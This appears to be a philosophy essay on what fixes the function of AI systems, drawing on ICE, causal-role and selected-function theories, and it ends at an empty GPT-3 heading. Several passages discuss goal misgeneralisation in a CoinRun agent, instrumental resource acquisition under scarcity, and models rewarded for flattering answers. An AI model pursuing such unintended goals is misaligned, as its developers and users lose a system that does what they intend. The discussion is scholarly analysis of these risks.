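Most people have never tested the things they use or studied how they work. Houkes (2006), in *Knowledge of artefact functions*, argues that knowledge of an artifact's proper function rests mainly on testimony and on a social division of labour, in which designers tell users how they *ought* to use things. Knowledge of natural objects has no such element; a geologist who describes a stone does not set rules for how people ought to use it.

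In *Finding the corkscrew*, a reply to Houkes, Morton (2006) illustrates the role of testimony with a guest alone in a cabin full of designer objects she cannot recognise. By trial and error she learns to open cans, cook and sleep comfortably in a bed she had taken for a freezer. The owner then arrives and explains that what she thought was a very bad corkscrew is a holder for dental floss, and that the corkscrew is the pair of objects she took for toothbrushes. She had learned from her experiments what she could do with the objects, which Morton calls their *possible* functions, but only in some cases what they were for. Morton thinks she could have got further by considering how the objects fitted together, since a house is unlikely to contain six can openers and no bed.

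People who use a general-purpose chatbot are in a similar position to the guest, except that the company behind it may have no explanation to offer. The company can tell them which uses it had in mind, but for many other uses it can rely only on its own trials or on reports from users.

De Ridder and Houkes make compatible claims about designers' authority, since De Ridder describes the standard a product should meet and Houkes describes the evidence that it meets it. De Ridder argues that if we know what a competent designer intended, we need no other support for a claim about what the product *ought* to do. If a car fails to start, its owner can insist that it ought to start because engineers built it to provide transport, even if she has never driven it before. She has no such claim against a car that used to lull her child to sleep and no longer does. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the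 Construction of Use Plans*, holds that experience soon replaces the designer's word. People trust a new car because somebody designed it for transport, but they trust a five-year-old car because it has been getting them to work. A designer's word can therefore settle what a product ought to do for as long as the plan for its use lasts, but it matters less as evidence of what the product does as users gather their own.

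De Ridder's argument assumes that designers are competent, which he calls an essential assumption. They must tend to have correct beliefs about how their products work, build them skilfully and tell the truth about them. He thinks the assumption is warranted in modern societies, where designers who fail these expectations face sanctions. It is doubtful that developers of language models know how their products work, since they can trace so little of a model's computation. The developer of the hospital's system can still be competent in a narrower sense if it tests carefully and reports the results honestly.

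The ICE theory gives an odd result if the developer is dishonest, for example by inventing its test results. The developer could not justify its belief that the system summarises well, so it could not justifiably ascribe that function to the system. Its customer, the hospital, could, because it had good reason to trust the documents.

### Proper use and users who become designers

Houkes and Vermaas distinguish two ways of assessing use. Use is *rational* if the plan is a sensible means to the user's goal. It is *proper* if it follows a plan that has an established social standing, typically because recognised designers devised and communicated it. The two can come apart in both directions:

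| | Hair dryer | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Proper and rational | Drying hair as the manual describes | Drafting a summary that a clinician then checks |
| Proper but not rational | Following the manual of a dryer whose heater is too weak | Following the instructions on a ward whose notes the system handles badly |
| Improper but rational | Soothing a baby with the noise | Asking for possible diagnoses and investigating each one |
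| Improper and not rational | Drying hair in the shower | Copying a suggested diagnosis into the record unchecked |

The table assumes facts about the hospital that someone would have to establish. The developer's warning makes it improper to ask for diagnoses, but whether it is rational depends on how good the suggestions are and what the doctors do with them.

A user who invents a use can also become a designer, because in Houkes's view "designer" is a role filled by anyone who constructs a use plan and communicates it. Gardeners did this, without any brewery's involvement, when they found that beer keeps slugs off vegetables and told other gardeners. A person who keeps the plan to herself is a borderline case. The designer also doesn't have to make anything. The chemist Spencer Silver was trying to develop a strong glue and produced a very weak one. It was a failure under the plan he had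 communicated, but another designer later found a plan that needed a weak glue, for removable sticky notes.

Vermaas and Houkes require a theory of artifact functions to do four things: separate proper functions from accidental ones, allow for malfunction, connect functions with physical structure, and allow new inventions to have functions. In *Of marigold beer* (2003), Beth Preston replies that intentionalist theories, including theirs, fail the first requirement. If, as their theory allows, any gardener can give beer a function by passing on a plan for its use to a neighbour, then killing slugs seems to be as much a function of beer as refreshing drinkers.

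Houkes answers that societies privilege professional designers' plans, socially and legally, though those plans are not always more effective. This restores the distinction but weakens the maker's authority. A brewery's plan outranks a gardener's only because institutions treat it that way, and that treatment can change. Morton notes that duct tape and the crucifix each began with one purpose and now have a quite different accepted function.

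### The hospital's system under the three conditions

The developer meets all three conditions for summarising. It believes that the system can turn ward notes into a summary, and that the hospital's routine informs family doctors partly because of this (I). It has test results (C), and it gave the hospital instructions (E). However, a clinician reads every summary before the hospital sends it, which complicates the C condition. If she rewrote most of them, family doctors would still be well informed, but the system would have contributed little. The developer therefore needs evidence about the system's drafts, not just evidence that family doctors are satisfied.

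The developer has no plan for using the system for diagnosis, has not tested it for that purpose, and has told staff not to use it that way. But suppose a ward doctor pastes in a puzzling patient's notes, asks for ten possible diagnoses, and orders tests for any she had overlooked. She meets the I condition because she believes that the system can suggest diagnoses worth checking and that this helps her. She meets the E condition once she shows her colleagues how to do the same.

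Whether she meets the C condition depends on how much she claims. A few good suggestions may justify her in believing that the system sometimes produces ideas worth checking, but not that it reliably includes the right diagnosis, partly because she may never hear about the diagnoses it left out. Vermaas and Houkes distinguish innovative use, which rests on everyday knowledge, from *professional redesign*, which rests on technological knowledge and systematic experience. If the hospital ran the system on several hundred old cases with known diagnoses and then wrote instructions based on the results, it would have moved from innovative use to something like redesign without changing the software.

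Evnine thinks doctors make a new kind of thing only if they set out to change the norms for using the old one, whereas Houkes's theory requires only that they have a plan for use and someone to tell about it.

### A general-purpose model with a chat box

Now suppose that the developer releases the underlying model to the public on a web page with an empty text box and a link to a usage policy, which forbids activities such as writing malicious software. Through the text box, the developer communicates part of a plan, since people know they can type in it and expect an answer, but does not communicate a goal. The usage policy prohibits some goals and leaves the rest open.

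The I condition is hard to apply because it requires a particular capacity and a plan with a goal, but each user brings her own goal. Under the C condition, the developer may have good evidence for tasks it has tested and little or none for others. Under the E condition, the developer has passed on whatever plans appear in its demonstrations and advertisements. The usual order of design is partly reversed, because the developer may learn its users' goals by studying what they typed.

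Vermaas and Houkes doubted whether their analysis suits software design, which may focus on describing a product that performs certain functions and much less on developing plans for its use. Their doubt hardly applies to the hospital's system, whose instructions give a plan for use, but it seems to apply to the bare chat box. There are three main ways to respond to this doubt.

**The plan is too general to fix any function.** On this view, if the developer has communicated no goal, the model's capacities have nothing to contribute to, and so the model has no function. Houkes and Vermaas came close to this position when they discussed mobile phones and electronic organisers, which "play a role in many determinate use plans, or none clearly". The view avoids crediting the developer with plans it never made. But it goes too far if the developer has demonstrated the model translating letters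 and tested it on translation, because that is a determinate plan with evidence behind it. A phone does not lose the function of making calls because it also has an alarm clock. A user who asks for a translation and gets gibberish also surely has grounds for complaint, yet it is hard to believe that a model with no function could fail.

**The function is the generic one of carrying out instructions.** Engineers already describe functions at different levels. Vermaas shows that under one design method the function of a hair dryer is getting dry hair, and under another it is transforming cold air and electricity into hot air. "Carrying out instructions" would be a description of the second sort, which leaves out the user's goal. This description explains why gibberish is a failure, and it fits post-training, where developers reward models for following requests. With the usage policy added,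 the function becomes carrying out *permitted* instructions, so refusing to write malicious software is not a failure.

The C condition is a problem for this response. The manufacturer of an ordinary computer can say that the machine executes any program written in its instruction set, because engineers designed a circuit for each instruction and can check it. A model's developer has no comparable basis for believing that the model can carry out any permitted request in ordinary language, and that belief would be false anyway. The developer could justify believing that the model carries out *many* requests, but that description, like "a helpful assistant", is too vague for the hospital to learn anything from it about discharge summaries.

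On one view, a general model is like a material or a component, and functions arise only when someone builds a product on it. The hospital's system acquired its function when somebody wrote instructions for discharge summaries and tested them. Vermaas and Houkes allow for this, since they hold that the designers of components communicate use plans to other designers. The model's developer can tell software companies how to connect the model to their products and what it costs to run, without considering ward notes at all. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that artifacts have no inner principle that confines them to their makers' intended functions, and that training objectives, deployment objectives, institutions' aims and users' intentions can all differ.

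As it stands, this view draws the distinction in the wrong place, because the ICE theory does not require anyone to build anything. A teacher who works out how to use the chat page to practise French conversation, checks that it works for her pupils and shows other teachers has met the theory's requirements. Under the theory, a general-purpose model acquires a function whenever someone makes a plan for using it, has grounds to believe that the model can do what the plan requires, and passes the plan on. The model's developer will have done this for some uses, product companies for others, and people such as the teacher and the ward doctor for still others.

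Once amended, this is the best of the three responses, and it keeps a version of premise 1. Designers' plans fix functions, but the person who designs a particular use may have had no part in making the model. When the function comes from the teacher's plan, the company that trained the model has no special knowledge of what the model is for.

### Ferrario's kinds of AI systems

In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Andrea Ferrario, of the University of Zürich, uses designers' intentions to decide when two AI systems are of the same kind and when they are the same system. He adapts a framework that Vermaas developed with Massimiliano Carrara. Ferrario sorts systems by *techno-function*, the technical capability that the designers intend, expressed in a form such as "to predict X using Y". He considers labels such as "prediction" and "generation" too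 broad, because "prediction" would put medical risk scores, dating services and military targeting software in one kind. He compares this to classing chairs and tables together as four-legged objects that support other things.

More detailed descriptions give narrower kinds, each inside the last (φ<sub>1</sub> ⊃ φ<sub>2</sub> ⊃ … ⊃ φ<sub>n</sub>). The hospital's system might belong to the kind "generates text from text", within that to "generates summaries from documents", and within that to "generates discharge summaries from ward notes". Ferrario leaves the choice of level to the purpose of the inquiry. But the choice decides whether the system's kind includes the diagnoses on the wards, which count as text generated from text but not as discharge summaries. Someone who wanted to know whether the system was *for* diagnosis would have to ask about plans and evidence, because picking a level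 would not settle the question.

To a techno-function Ferrario adds a *trustworthiness profile*, a set of commitments such as keeping accuracy above 90%, and a level that measures how well the system keeps them over time. In his simplest example the only commitment is accuracy, and the level τ at time t is:

τ(t) = 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9; 0.5 if it is at least 0.7 but below 0.9; 0 otherwise.

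Two systems of one kind are identical at a given time if they have the same profile and the same level. Ferrario imagines a company that sells copies of a tool for detecting bone fractures to two hospitals. One hospital retrains its copy often on carefully chosen data, and the other does so rarely and without proper checks. The copies come to perform differently, and Ferrario concludes that they are no longer the same system. On the ICE theory, the two copies could keep the same function, because both hospitals follow the same plan, and we would say that one copy now performs it worse. That seems the more natural description, and it is more useful to the second hospital, which needs to know that its tool has fallen below its original standard. Still, Ferrario's example shows how quickly a maker's document can go out of date, since what the company wrote about the tool at the time of sale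 may be true in one hospital and false in the other.

The two accounts also treat evidence differently. Ferrario defines a techno-function by what designers intend, but he also describes the corresponding kind as consisting of artifacts *capable* of performing it. Designers can intend a function that their artifact can't perform, as with the matchstick spacecraft, and he has no equivalent of the C condition on what a designer must know before naming a techno-function. His commitments partly serve that purpose because they come with methods of evaluation, but these methods measure how well a system does what its designers already say it is for.

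Ferrario's treatment of general-purpose models is fairly consistent with the view that functions arise from particular plans. He counts a trained model as an artifact and part of an AI system, but not as a system itself, so his kinds apply to the hospital's product but not to the model inside it. A chatbot with its interface is a system, however, and its techno-function is as hard to state as its use plan. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, equates techno-function with the "intended purpose" of European law, but warns that this needs some care for systems built on large language models. He recommends that providers report intended purposes more precisely and in a form that others can test. The C condition gives a reason for this recommendation, because no trial could justify a belief as vague as "this system assists clinicians".

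## Functions set by operation, by users and by training

On the ICE theory, a thing gets a function from someone's plan for using it, and that person may be a ward doctor rather than the developer. Other philosophers think functions can exist without any plan. For example, the human heart's function is to pump blood, though nobody designed it. If artifacts can get their functions the way hearts do, premise 1 is false, and developers may have to investigate what their own systems are for.

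### The part a thing plays in a larger system

The American philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that to state a thing's function is to say how it helps some larger system do what it does. His definition involves a part *x*, a system *s*, and an analysis *A* that explains how *s* is able to do something, which he writes as ψ. In slightly simplified form:

- The function of *x* in *s*, relative to *A*, is to φ if and only if *x* can φ in *s*, and *A* correctly explains the ability of *s* to ψ partly by appealing to the ability of *x* to φ.

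A trait's *causal-role function* is any causal role it plays within a complex system, as *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains. The heart's contractions, for example, have the function of moving blood around the body. Similarly, a bicycle chain has the function of carrying force from the pedals to the back wheel, which helps explain how pedalling moves the bicycle forward. The chain would have the same function if the bicycle had fallen together by chance in a scrapyard, because the definition doesn't refer to intentions or history.

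The standard difficulty for Cummins's definition is malfunction. The definition requires that *x* can φ, so a snapped chain, which can't carry force, no longer has that function. The cyclist would still say that the chain is *supposed* to carry force. A defender could call the chain defective by comparing it with intact ones on other bicycles, but this works only while most chains do. If a flood rusted every bicycle chain in the world, they would all be defective, but comparing them with each other wouldn't show it.

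The definition also gives things too many functions. The hospital's system helps the ward diagnose patients, so it has a diagnostic function relative to an analysis of how the ward does that, whatever the developer wrote in the instructions. But if it sometimes leaves medicines out of its summaries, it also has a function relative to an analysis of how the hospital sends patients home with the wrong prescriptions. An accident investigator would find that analysis useful, but nobody would say that the system is *for* causing errors.

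Causal-role functions are more useful for describing the inside of a model. Anthropic's researchers traced the two paths by which their model adds numbers, and they could describe what each path contributes to addition without needing to ask what anyone had intended.

### What earlier copies did

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, defines a thing's function by its history instead. Roughly, a thing has F as its *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Philosophers also call this a *selected function*. Past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why animals still have hearts. Hearts also thump, but the thumping didn't help animals survive, so it isn't a function.

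The same reasoning works for ordinary artifacts. Factories make umbrellas because earlier umbrellas kept people dry. An umbrella that blows inside out the first time it is used still has the function of keeping off rain, since its failure does not change what earlier umbrellas did. Millikan can therefore explain malfunction, which Cummins cannot.

But if a thing's functions come only from what earlier copies of it did, the first umbrella had no function, even when it worked perfectly in the rain.

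Under Millikan's second clause, even a new item can *derive* a function F from its producer, if the producer has the function of bringing about F and normally does so by making items of that sort. For example, a locksmith's machine may cut a key in a new shape. People keep such machines because they make keys that open locks, so the new key is for opening its lock. The first umbrella could derive its function from its inventor's intention, if intentions have the function of getting things done. This would restore some of the designer's authority over inventions, though not over things with a long history of copying.

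### Preston's combination

Beth Preston combines Cummins's theory with Millikan's but refuses to reintroduce designers' intentions. She opposes what she calls the *centralised control model*, in which a designer completes a plan in her head and somebody then carries it out as faithfully as possible. According to Koslicki, Preston thinks human action is mostly collaborative and improvised, because plans are incomplete and people have to be creative while carrying them out. Her description fits the making of Olmo 3, whose developers ran stages of training several times and chose among the results.

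Preston calls Cummins's functions *system functions* and keeps the name "proper function" for Millikan's. Suppose an inventor builds the first working can-opener. Its handle and cutting wheel enable it to open cans, so it immediately has the system function of opening cans. If people then copy it because it works, opening cans becomes a proper function of the copies. A new use for an old object can become a proper function in the same way.

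Suppose the first can-opener does not open cans. It lacks the ability that a system function requires, and it has no ancestors to give it a proper function. Preston accepts that it "has no function, either proper or system". She knows that this conflicts with our intuitions and recommends disregarding them. In her view, theories based on intentions have failed to show a real difference between designers' and users' intentions, so a failed invention should be treated like a user's failed experiment with an existing tool.

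We can still criticise the device without saying it has a function. The inventor can complain that it does not do what she wanted, and a customer can complain that the seller promised something that opens cans. Preston gives up only the claim that the device itself is defective. Koslicki objects that this leaves it unclear what kind of thing the failed device is.

Preston's verdict creates more problems for AI, because developers often sell systems for tasks that no earlier system has done. If the first system for summarising psychiatric notes garbles them from the day a hospital installs it, then on Preston's view the hospital cannot say that the system is malfunctioning and has to rely on what the developer promised. The developer's written description then matters a great deal as a commitment that the hospital can enforce, but it is not a report of a function that the system already has.

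It is also hard to say when a model is new. A company that runs the same weights on a thousand computers has made copies, but the status of a successor trained from scratch is less clear. Olmo 3 did worse than Olmo 2 on a test of factual knowledge. If Olmo 3 counts as a descendant that people made partly because Olmo 2 answered factual questions well, it may have inherited the function of answering them and be performing it worse. If it counts as a prototype, it has no function to inherit. The biological theories were designed for hearts, which come from other hearts, and do not settle whether Olmo 3 is a descendant or a prototype.

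Preston's theory does explain how users could change what the hospital's system is for. If the system suggests diagnoses successfully, doing so is at first only a system function. Suppose that after two years the hospital renews its licence mainly because doctors value the suggestions, and other hospitals buy the system for the same reason. Suggesting diagnoses would then help explain why copies of the system exist, which would make it a proper function, even if the developer still believed it was selling a summariser.

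### Training as selection

So far, hospitals and manufacturers have done the selecting. Several philosophers argue that something similar happens inside a model while it is still in training. Each step of training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the training objective L, also called the *loss*. In the simplest version:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η∇L(θ<sub>old</sub>)

Here ∇L is the list of numbers that shows how fast L would change with each weight, and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Calculus gives the approximate result:

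L(θ<sub>new</sub>) ≈ L(θ<sub>old</sub>) − η‖∇L(θ<sub>old</sub>)‖²

The quantity after the minus sign is never negative, so a small enough step should not raise the loss on the text that the algorithm used to calculate it. The argument from training to function then runs as follows:

1. If something persists because of an effect it had, producing that effect is its selected function.
2. Training moves the weights in directions that lower the loss, and later steps tend to undo changes that raise it.
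3. So many patterns inside a finished model persist because they helped to lower the loss.
4. A pattern can lower the loss by doing something specific, such as keeping track of whom "she" refers to.
5. So doing that specific thing is the pattern's selected function, whether or not any developer knows about the pattern.

If the model confuses a patient with her daughter halfway through a long note, the pattern that tracks whom "she" refers to has malfunctioned, even though no engineer wrote down the standard it failed to meet.

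Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use this reasoning as one of five ways to test whether language models have internal states that represent the world. They argue that evolution and training both optimise, and that this creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They therefore reject as irrelevant the objection that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights to reduce loss.

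Their reply addresses randomness but not another difference between natural selection and training. Natural selection depends on how organisms actually fared, whereas a training step depends on a calculation about which small change would help, so a new pattern appears before it has done anything useful. The pattern has a selected function only if it survives later steps because it helps, which is why the argument needs the second half of premise 2. Some patterns may survive only because they do no harm. Like the woodcarver's shavings, they would be products of the process but have no function.

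In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use selection to argue that a model's internal states can have meaning of their own, not just the meaning human readers give them. On the theories of meaning they adopt, a state can misrepresent something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. They distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from *ultimate* functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately.

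Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplest example is post-training. Suppose judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and developers train the model to favour the chosen answers. Internal states that carry information about the world persist because they help the model produce true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that carrying this information is the states' function, and that the states can have this function even if the model still makes mistakes.

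Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more cautiously, that pre-training can have the same effect in limited domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's internal activity alone, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the internal state for a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that the state's function is to carry information about the board, because tracking the board helped the model to predict legal moves.

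Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, is not persuaded. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would probably learn to predict the next word very well, so success at prediction doesn't show that a model has any function concerned with the world. Grindrod credits the point about prediction to the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued that the task concerns only relations between words. Butlin has since modified his position, and even in his earlier work he thought a chatbot for medical triage might be different, because its function would be to find out what was wrong with a patient.

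Grindrod also doubts that post-training can supply what pre-training lacks. Models were already impressive before post-training, and he finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether meaning is present. But even a short period of training could give an existing state a new function, just as a small modification can turn a van into an ambulance. Grindrod's argument is stronger if post-training leaves most states as they were, since it would then have selected very few of them for accuracy.

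Grindrod prefers to apply Millikan's theory to words. People keep using a word partly because earlier uses served a purpose for speakers and hearers. A model trained on those uses produces the word partly because of that purpose. On this view, "penicillin" in a model-written discharge summary can mean penicillin even if nothing in the network has the function of tracking the drug.

These philosophers mainly ask what a model's states or words *mean*. Showing what the whole model is *for* takes a further argument. A state inside Othello-GPT may have the function of tracking the board, but it doesn't follow that Othello-GPT is for playing Othello. Butlin reasons in the opposite direction, from the function of the whole system to what its parts are likely to represent, so he needs to know that function first.

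### Which effect did training select?

A selected function is the effect that explains why a thing persisted, but several effects usually occur together. In the standard example, frogs and toads have brain cells that respond when a fly passes, and these cells helped their ancestors catch food. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses a version in which the cells represent flies. Goldstein and Levinstein, following the philosopher Karen Neander, say the cells represent small, dark, moving objects. If a speck of dirt sets off the cells, this is an error only under the first description. The ancestors' history fits both descriptions because the small, dark, moving objects around them were often flies.

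The same problem arises in training, where we can state it exactly. Let D be the set of training examples, and let F and G be two features that a model might respond to. Suppose that:

F(x) = G(x) for every x in D

If two models differ only in that one responds to F and the other to G, they behave identically on every training example and so have the same loss on D. Even someone with a perfect record of the loss therefore cannot tell from it whether training selected a response to F or to G.

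Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) created such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training, so going for the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Agents missed the coin less often if it had also been moved in a small share of their training levels.

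Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* explains that it differs from other failures in new conditions because the model stays competent instead of acting randomly or failing entirely.

On one view, the function of the agent's running was to get the coin, because the coin produced the reward that strengthened the behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin is then malfunctioning. On another view, the function was to reach the end of the level, because that is what the agent had learned to seek. The agent is then performing its function, but its developers wanted something else. The experiment with the moved coin shows which goal guides the agent's behaviour, but not which view of its function is right, since both are consistent with what the agent does.

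Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about determinacy misguided. They regard theories of representation as scientific theories, which should be judged by how well they explain behaviour. This is a reasonable answer for someone studying how a model works. We can explain why the agent missed the coin by saying that it responds to the end of the level, without asking what the response was really for. But this is less helpful to someone who wants a standard for the agent to meet, because whether running past the coin counts as a malfunction depends on what the response was for, and the explanation leaves that open.

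A hospital could face the same uncertainty. Suppose that in all the notes a developer used for training, the last medicine the doctor mentioned was also the one the patient went home with. A model that copied the last medicine mentioned would have done as well in training as one that worked out the current prescription. If a new ward's notes listed old medicines at the end, the copying model would put an old medicine in its summaries. The developer would call those summaries wrong, but it would be relying on its own purpose and on medical practice, because the training history is consistent with either function.

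Another difficulty is that each stage of training rewards something different. Pre-training strengthens whatever helps predict text, including text that contains common mistakes. Post-training strengthens whatever leads judges to prefer an answer. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges rank answers purely by accuracy, but real judges can miss errors or prefer an answer that flatters them. States that help produce true answers and states that help produce convincing ones may then both persist because the judges liked the results.

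Giving priority to the most recent stage of training, as some philosophers of biology do when an organ has changed its use, may not settle what a model's function is. Post-training methods normally include a constraint that keeps the model fairly close to its earlier behaviour. A state from pre-training may therefore survive because it pleases the judges, because the constraint protects it, or because nothing in post-training affected it. There may be several answers to what function training gave the model, and different parts of the model may need different answers.

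### Functions from deployment

The 2026 abstract recommends giving up functions based on training history, at least for deciding what a model's states represent. It argues that AI systems are artifacts, which people produce and use for their own purposes, and that their functions should reflect this. It defines a *deployment function* at two levels:

- A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
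- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has that function, even though its developers first trained it to predict tokens. The functions of its components are harder to determine, because nobody chose the components individually. According to the abstract, the philosopher Hurshman concluded in 2024 that components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

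The abstract's answer uses the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Modern analysis traces this durability to minerals that form tiny plates and resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals' function was to form the plates because that is how they contributed to the builders' purpose. Similarly, a component can have a function that no developer knows about, as long as it contributes to a purpose that the system has.

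The proposal adds the standard that Cummins's theory lacked. A component that stops making its usual contribution is failing, because the whole system is supposed to do something. The proposal also suits researchers who look inside a model to find out why it fails at its current job and care little about what an earlier stage of training rewarded. In the example of the last medicine mentioned, the system's job is to report the current prescription, so failing to report it is a mistake whatever the training notes rewarded.

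But the definition is too permissive. Like the simple intentional theory, it requires no evidence that a thing can do what people want of it, so a chatbot that a company deployed to predict earthquakes would have that function even if it couldn't predict them. The definition also joins designers, deployers and users with "or", so it doesn't determine whose purpose sets the standard when the developer forbids diagnosis and the doctors use the system for it anyway.

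### Ends that nobody chose

Even when people agree on what a system should do, it may acquire further aims. Willem Fourie's *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* explains this through Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on only because its makers and users impose that end on it. The bed's wood keeps its own nature, however, which is why the bed can burn.

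Fourie also regards a trained model as the material from which a company builds a service. By this reasoning, the hospital system's ability to suggest diagnoses belongs to the language model it was built from, not to its role as a summariser. This doesn't settle whether the system has acquired a diagnostic function, but it explains how a product can do things unrelated to the purpose its makers imposed.

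Fourie identifies two sources of unintended ends. One is *hypothetical necessity*, Aristotle's term for what must be true for an end to be achieved. A bed, for example, needs a stable and roughly level surface, although wood has no natural tendency to form one. Similarly, if developers reward an AI system for planning far ahead and then put it in an environment where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to succeed, even if nobody listed that as a goal. Fourie calls this the ordinary working of an imposed end, not a malfunction.

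The other source is accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Neither went there to settle the debt. In an AI system, the training data, a user's request and a feature of the surroundings may combine to produce behaviour that nobody intended. The CoinRun agent's preference for the end of the level seems closer to accident. Getting coins does not generally require reaching the end, and the two went together only because the designers had put the coin there.

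Fourie concludes that developers should manage these tendencies by shaping a system's ends, constraints and surroundings, because debugging cannot remove them all. His argument is stronger for accidents, which nobody can foresee completely, than for hypothetical necessity. Most ends can be reached in more than one way. For example, a system short of resources could acquire more, use less or ask for help, and developers can reward some of these responses and forbid others. If an unintended end follows from the task and the environment, someone can also work it out in advance.

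### Who would know the function

The theories send us to different people for an answer.

| What fixes the function | Who is best placed to know it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| The part it plays in a larger system (Cummins) | An experimenter | Tests that change one part and observe the effect on the whole |
| Why people kept or copied the product (Millikan, Preston) | A historian of its users and buyers | Records of who renewed or copied it, and why |
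| What training preserved (Goldstein and Levinstein; Coelho Mollo and Millière) | A historian of the training run, working with an experimenter | The data, objectives and intermediate versions, and tests on the finished model |
| What people design, deploy or use it for | Engineers, managers or users for the system; an experimenter for its parts | Knowledge of their purposes; tests of what each part contributes |
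| Ends imposed from outside, and what they require (Fourie) | An engineer for the imposed ends; an analyst or experimenter for the rest | The objectives and a description of the environment |

A developer can fill several of these roles if it sets the objectives, keeps the training records and runs the experiments.

Understanding what an AI system has learned often requires both studying its training history and running experiments. Someone who noticed that every coin stood at the end of its level during training could suspect that the agent might have learned the wrong goal, but would need an experiment to confirm it. Moving the coin would show what the agent does, but the training history would still be needed to explain why. That history is much harder to study for a large language model, because no one can read trillions of tokens and list every pair of features that happen to coincide.

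The user or the buyer may know the function of the hospital's system best. On Preston's theory, the developer's engineers could understand every step of the training and still not know that hospitals were renewing their licences because of its diagnoses, which a procurement manager with no knowledge of neural networks could tell them.

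## Capabilities that developers did not anticipate

According to premise 4 of the argument from making, knowing an artifact's function brings knowledge of its limits. An ability that surprises its developers is evidence against this premise, because they had either misjudged the limit or never considered where it was. People debated whether machines could surprise their makers long before language models existed.

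### Whether machines do only what people order

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". On a strong reading of this remark, whoever programs a machine already knows everything it will do.

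Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. This reply is weak, since a more careful person might not have been surprised. He also argued, more convincingly, that people do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know it. Hobbes, for example, knew the definition of a circle but still thought he could square one.

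In his last reply, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but could still predict its behaviour to some extent, though he did not say how much. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The Anthropic researchers who had to investigate how their own model adds two numbers were in much the same position as Turing's teacher.

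Ten years later the American mathematician Norbert Wiener was more worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous. The paper carries a warning under its title that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers", and Wiener feared that people would understand what a fast machine was doing too late to correct it. One of his examples was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel had listed features of a board position that might matter, and the program adjusted how much each one counted as it gained experience, until it played better than he did.

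Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusion in the journal *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own, or followed from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel did not change his mind, and much later he still called Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation an "obsession".

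Samuel was right about where a program's behaviour comes from, but that does not mean the programmer knows what the behaviour will be. He wrote the rules for adjusting the program, and its playing strength came from those rules and the games it learned from. He needed the program to learn the best settings because he could not write them down in advance. Language model developers use even more material that they have not examined, since no one can read trillions of tokens of training text.

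### Three ways to be surprised

An ability can be "unanticipated" in three senses:

- **Not intended:** the developer had no plan that included it.
- **Not predicted:** the developer did not expect, before training, that this model would have it.
- **Not noticed until after release:** the developer's own tests missed it, or there were no such tests.

Whether a developer intended a behavior is a separate question from whether anyone could have predicted it. Samuel intended his program to play well but could not predict how it would weigh each feature of the board. In the hospital example, the developer never intended its system to suggest diagnoses and didn't notice that it could until after the doctors had begun asking for them, but someone who had read about other general-purpose systems could have predicted it.

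Abilities that developers did not intend, did not predict, or did not notice before release bear on their authority differently. An unintended ability shows only that a thing can do more than it was made for, as when a hair dryer soothes a baby. If developers failed to predict an ability, knowing the design and the training recipe was not enough. If they failed to notice it before release, their testing was not enough either. This last kind is the most serious for a developer who wants to certify what a system cannot do, because it counts against claims based on evidence as well as claims based on having made the system.

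Whether an ability counts as predicted also depends on how precisely we describe it. A developer may correctly expect its next model to be better at mathematics without knowing which problems it will solve.

### GPT-3 and learning from examples

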